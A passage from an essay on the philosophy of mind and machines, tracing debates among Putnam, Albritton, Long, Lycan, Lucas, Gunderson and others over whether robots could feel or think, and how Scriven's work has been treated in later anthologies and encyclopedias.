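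The *Journal of Philosophy* printed Putnam's paper with the abstract of a comment by Rogers Albritton, "Mere Robots and Others". Albritton had some sympathy with what he took to be Putnam's main lesson about other minds, and quoted Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. But he found Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He doubted that human beings have the kind of psychology that isomorphism presupposes, and found it neither clear nor plausible that every psychological account has a parallel physical one. Even granting both points, he wondered what it would amount to if we accepted an endlessly talking robot as one of us. He did not deny that we might do so "helplessly", which is a difficulty for Putnam's appeal to a decision, because people who cannot help accepting a robot have not decided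 to accept it.

### Long's defence of Ziff

Long defended Ziff in a 1994 essay and again in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*. Ziff had mainly appealed to the way we talk, and Long adds an explanation of why life should matter. He starts from Wittgenstein's observation that we cannot see how a stone could have sensations, but when we look at a wriggling fly, the idea of pain seems to get a foothold. Long argues that movement alone cannot explain the difference, since a toy beetle with a watch battery might wriggle just as well. We see the fly as trying to get away because we know that flies feed, avoid threats and resist confinement. Behaviour is evidence of a mind when it comes from the creature's own needs and interests, and Long thinks that only living things have these.

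This improves on Ziff's point about programming. Ziff's point was that the engineer might have made the robot cry out at something else. Long's objection applies even if the robot cries out on all the right occasions, because the purposes behind its behaviour belong to its designers. A robot may recharge itself to keep running smoothly, but Long says its smooth running is "our concern, not its concern".

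William Lycan takes the opposite view in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), first published in 1998. His "goose-gander thesis" is that every objection to conscious experience in machines applies equally to humans. Lycan describes an android called Harry, whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a talented American adult's, and says that we have the same evidence about Harry's mind as about one another's. He sees no reason why it should matter whether purposes come from nature or from an engineer, especially since experience will change Harry's program over time. Long replies that Harry's purposes still trace back to the people who made him.

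Lycan's next example makes that reply harder to defend. Hubert, like the person in Harnad's example, is a living human being assembled by scientists. Long accepts that Hubert would have a mind, provided that his cells form a growing and functioning organism. So having designers does not by itself deprive a creature of its own purposes. Long must say that how the creature now works is what matters, and this makes it harder to dismiss a robot that has to find electricity every day or be destroyed, particularly if its makers died long ago and nobody else wants it to keep running.

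In a still harder case, a virus attacks Henrietta's nervous system, and surgeons replace all her neurons, one by one, with microchips. Throughout, she says that her experiences are as vivid as ever. Long once held that she would lose her mind when her biological brain died. He later allowed that an electronic brain in an otherwise living body might count as part of an organism, so her thoughts and feelings could survive. But if the surgeons go on to replace the rest of her body, he thinks the result might well be "cold and dead inside". Henrietta could then keep her feelings after losing her entire brain but lose them when the rest of her body is replaced, although the chips that control what she says have not changed. Long can point to evidence that chemicals released in the body play a part in emotion, but he admits that engineers might conceivably copy their function.

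The philosopher Oswald Hanfling, whom Long also answers, describes a case closer to Albritton's worry. Edward, a respected colleague for years, reveals that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks we would not take back what we had said about Edward's feelings, because we do not treat others as sentient on the basis of evidence about their insides. Long suspects we would not believe Edward. If Edward proved his claim by letting someone dismantle him, we might well take back some of what we had said.

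Long considers the possibility that people who lived with such androids would gradually stretch the concept of mind to include them, so that the question would have no plain true or false answer. This is close to Putnam's conclusion, but Long thinks we could resist it. We might speak of a robot's pain as children speak of a doll's, where it is appropriate to pretend to give the doll an aspirin but not to actually give it one. The comparison fits Edward less well, because children usually know that the doll feels nothing, while Edward's colleagues did not think they were pretending.

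## Anderson's 1964 anthology and Scriven's place in later histories

When Putnam presented Oscar to the American Philosophical Association in December 1964, students could already find most of the earlier debate in one 114-page book, *Minds and machines* (1964). The American logician Alan Ross Anderson had edited it for a Prentice-Hall series on contemporary philosophy. It cost $2.45 when Paluch (1965) reviewed it in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*.

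Anderson wrote an introduction and chose eight papers. PaperBackSwap's *Book Reviews of Minds and Machines* lists them in order: Turing's article of 1950, Scriven's of 1953, "Minds, Machines and Gödel" by J. R. Lucas, "The Imitation Game" by Keith Gunderson, Putnam's "Minds and Machines", Ziff's "The Feelings of Robots" and the replies to Ziff by J. J. C. Smart and Ninian Smart. All but Putnam's first appeared in the British journals *Mind*, *Philosophy* and *Analysis*. Scriven was therefore the first philosopher in the book to answer Turing. Lucas and Gunderson had not taken part in the exchanges about robots' feelings, and each raised a different objection to thinking machines.

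### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that no machine can do everything a mind can do. He read the paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them.

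Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in the system". If the system proved G, then G would be false, but a consistent system of this kind cannot prove such a falsehood about itself. So G cannot be proved in the system, which means that G is true.

Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has finitely many parts and can perform only finitely many types of operation, so we can write down its initial assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. Whatever it produces as true is then a theorem of the resulting system. That system has its own G, which the machine cannot produce as true, but we can see that G is true by following Gödel's reasoning.

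Lucas agreed that an engineer could build a second machine that produces the first one's G, but the second machine would have a G of its own. So would a machine that keeps adding such statements automatically, because it must add them by a finite rule, and Gödel's procedure applies to the enlarged system too. Lucas compared this to the fact that we can find a number greater than any given number, but not one greater than every number. He thought that engineers could simulate any piece of mind-like behaviour, but could not build one machine that simulated every piece. He could therefore accept MacKay's principle about exactly specified tests and still hold that each machine has a limit.

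Turing had foreseen this kind of argument and called a victory over one machine a "petty triumph", since another machine might do better. Lucas replied that he didn't need to defeat all machines at once. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be prepared to say which machine, and that he then needed to find only one thing that machine couldn't do.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, but Lucas needs G to be true unconditionally. Putnam had made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in his 1960 paper, which appears two papers after Lucas's in Anderson's book. Putnam pointed out that, for any machine, he could prove that if the machine is consistent then its G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, he would have to prove the machine consistent,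 which he is unlikely to manage for a machine as complicated as a human mind. Lucas did list doubts about consistency among the "deeper objections" to his argument, but the doubt he mentioned there was whether human beings are consistent.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would make little difference to the imitation game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a questioner trying to trap a computer this way would need extremely detailed information about its programming, which the game doesn't provide.

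Lucas wrote that a mechanical model is "dead" while the mind is "alive", which sounds like Scriven in 1953, but he put both words in quotation marks. By "alive" he meant that the mind can always go one better than any fixed system. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether the robot with the injured arm is in pain, since a robot might be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence and still be in agony.

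### Gunderson's toe-stepping game

Gunderson, an American philosopher, published his paper in *Mind* in 1964, the year of the anthology. He imagined a game in which the questioner puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to work out which of two people on the other side has stepped on it. He then replaced one of the players with a box that drops a rock on the foot. If the questioner can't tell the rock from a shoe, the box plays the game as well as a person, but it has not stepped on anyone's foot. In the same way, a machine might produce the right answers in Turing's game by some process other than thinking.

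He also objected that conversation is only one of the many things thinking people can do. He compared someone who credits a machine with thought because it can converse to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but only shows it picking up dust.

Saygın (1999), in *Turing Test and Conversation*, disagrees with the complaint that the test covers too little. Saygın argues that a program that could talk successfully with people would have to be a comprehensive system, and doubts that a "simple bag of tricks" would be enough. If a bag of tricks did consistently produce human-like behaviour, Saygın would accept that simple rules can generate it, but would also want to look at the code. This is a reasonable answer to the vacuum cleaner analogy, because people can talk about almost anything, and a good questioner can therefore test much more than a salesman can by having a vacuum cleaner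 pick up dust.

It doesn't answer Gunderson's example of the rock. But that example works because "stepping" describes how something is done as well as its result, since nothing can step without a foot. "Digging a hole" is less strict about how it is done, and we say that a mechanical excavator digs. Turing can hold that thinking is more like digging than stepping, and Gunderson's example gives us no reason to prefer the comparison with stepping.

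Gunderson's objection resembles the part of Scriven's 1953 argument where he says that behaviour can't show whether there is a mind behind it. Scriven went on to claim that a conscious thing must be alive. Gunderson's objection doesn't need this claim, so philosophers who rejected it could still use the objection.

### The paper Anderson reprinted

Anderson took Putnam's paper from *Dimensions of mind*, which also contained Scriven's "The Compleat Robot". He therefore had access to Scriven's newer position but chose a paper that gave his older one.

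Scriven's first paper was a sensible choice because it fits the rest of Anderson's selection better than "The Compleat Robot" would have. It came out in the same journal as Turing's, and Ziff had cited it in the article that the Smarts were answering. "The Compleat Robot" would have needed different papers around it, perhaps including Watanabe on machines made of protein.

The anthology was still misleading about Scriven's views. In it, he and Ziff both argue that robots cannot be conscious because they are not alive, but Scriven had abandoned his argument about five years before the book appeared. Readers in 1964 who did not know this would have taken the 1953 argument for his current view. They would also have missed his most distinctive proposal, the test of the honest robot, which has no counterpart in the other seven papers.

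### How Putnam's paper became a source of functionalism

Putnam's contribution to the New York symposium was much more influential. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists it with his 1967 paper among the early statements of machine-state functionalism. On this theory, a creature with a mind is a kind of Turing machine, and its mental states are the states listed in the machine's table. In Putnam's 1967 version, the table gives probabilities instead of certainties.

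The theory improves on behaviourism because the table relates each state to other states as well as to behaviour. A behaviourist might define the belief that it will rain as a disposition to take an umbrella, but someone who enjoys singing in the rain will have the belief and still leave the umbrella at home. A functionalist can say that the belief leads people to take an umbrella if they are also in the state of wanting to stay dry.

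But a Turing machine as a whole is in only one state of its table at a time, while a person can expect rain, want to stay dry and have a headache all at once. Most later functionalists therefore turned to a method that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1972, building on work by Frank Ramsey. To define pain this way, we start with a small theory: injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, and wincing. We then replace each mental word with a letter. The theory becomes the claim that there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing. A creature is in pain if it is in a state with the causes and effects that the theory gives *x*. The definition uses no mental words and doesn't mention nerve cells or flip-flops.

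If this theory is correct, the robot with the injured arm is in pain as long as one of its internal states has the right causes and effects. The encyclopedia entry uses the inorganic states of imaginary androids as a routine example. A functionalist can therefore reject, with little argument, Scriven's premise that only living things can be conscious. The 1960 test also matters much less, because although a robot's honest "Yes" may be good evidence that it is in pain, a dishonest robot, or one that had never learned English, could be in pain too.

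Putnam did not claim any of this in his 1960 paper. Hensel calls that paper's position "weak functionalism" and distinguishes it from the stronger claim in Putnam's later work. The weak version concerns only the logic of philosophers' problems about minds, so one can accept it without any view about what pain is. In 1964 Putnam still rejected the argument that Oscar can be angry because he fits the theory that gives "angry" its meaning. Lewis proposed something close to that argument eight years later.

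Historians who count Putnam's 1960 paper among the early functionalist theories are reading it partly in the light of what he wrote in 1967. This is fair, since he had already introduced the comparison with Turing machines and the idea that the material does not matter, but it means that the paper is famous partly because of his later work. Scriven, by contrast, became best known for his work on evaluation, the theory of how to judge educational programmes and the like, and no well-known doctrine of his about the mind led historians back to "The Compleat Robot".

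### Scriven in the later record

Of the eight papers in Anderson's anthology, only Turing's and Lucas's are in the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test. They are also the only two that Larry Hauser lists in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Scriven is missing from both lists, but so are Putnam, Ziff and both Smarts, so we shouldn't read his absence as a judgment on his work. Both entries are mainly about whether machines can think, and Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem bears on that question more obviously than an argument about life and consciousness does.

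Scriven's absence from Stuart Shieber's anthology *The Turing Test* (2004) is a little more surprising. Shieber included other philosophical reactions to Turing from *Mind*, among them Gunderson's paper and a short 1951 piece by Leonard Pinsky about machines with neuroses. Scriven's article had also appeared in *Mind*, and Anderson had printed it next to Turing's. Saygın's thesis, the basis of the survey *Turing Test* (2000) by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, has no separate section on the replies of the 1950s. It moves from Turing's article straight to the 1960s and 1970s, starting with a discussion of rocks and vacuum cleaners.

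Some of Scriven's ideas appear in these works without his name. The Stanford entry on the Turing test mentions machines that refuse to lie on moral grounds. The questioner could expose such machines by asking "Are you a machine?", so they would fail the imitation game however intelligent they were. Scriven's honest robot would fail in the same way, which is a good reason to keep his test separate from Turing's.

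Hauser considers the objection that machines lack a "life force", or will to live. His example comes from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which a bounty hunter notices that androids tend to give up under great pressure. Hauser replies that biologists no longer believe in such a force, and that the androids in the novel risk their "lives" to escape servitude. These replies do not address Scriven's 1953 argument, which did not depend on a special force or on how robots behave.

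McLaughlin and Rose come closest to the question Scriven asked in 1953. They cite Ziff and Long, but not Scriven, for the view that robots cannot feel because they are not alive. One reason may be that McLaughlin studied under both Ziff and Long. He thanks them for discussions in the late 1970s about whether robots could feel. The paper opens with the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, formed in Seattle in 1999. Scriven had joked about societies with almost exactly that name about forty years earlier.

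McLaughlin and Rose do not accept that a thing must be alive to feel. They admit that all known sentient beings are alive, but say that all known flying things were alive too until the Wright brothers' flight in December 1903. They overlook balloons, which flew earlier and support their point. The comparison shows that what is true of every known case may not be true of every possible case, so Scriven's first premise needs more support than a list of cases. It doesn't show that feeling resembles flying. We can explain why a wing produces lift whether it is made of bone or spruce, but we have no such explanation for pain.

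McLaughlin and Rose think that material may matter to feeling, and McLaughlin favours the view that a sentient silicon robot is impossible. In one of their studies, more people attributed feelings to a Venus flytrap than to a robot that behaved exactly like a newborn baby. They suggest that people regard the plant as more like us in composition and structure, but say this needs testing. The flytrap is also alive and the robot is not, so the result fits Scriven's old premise just as well. To separate the two explanations, a study would need something like Putnam's soft android, which is made of the right sort of material but is not clearly alive.

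Unlike the other later writers, Harris names Scriven and uses the paper that Anderson left out, describing the 1960 test in *The History of AI Rights Research*. He was looking for early discussions of what we might owe to robots, so he had reason to read a paper on how we could find out whether they suffer. Harris presents Scriven as a philosopher who would accept a robot as a person on its own word, whereas anyone who knew Scriven only from Anderson's anthology would think that no robot could ever persuade him.
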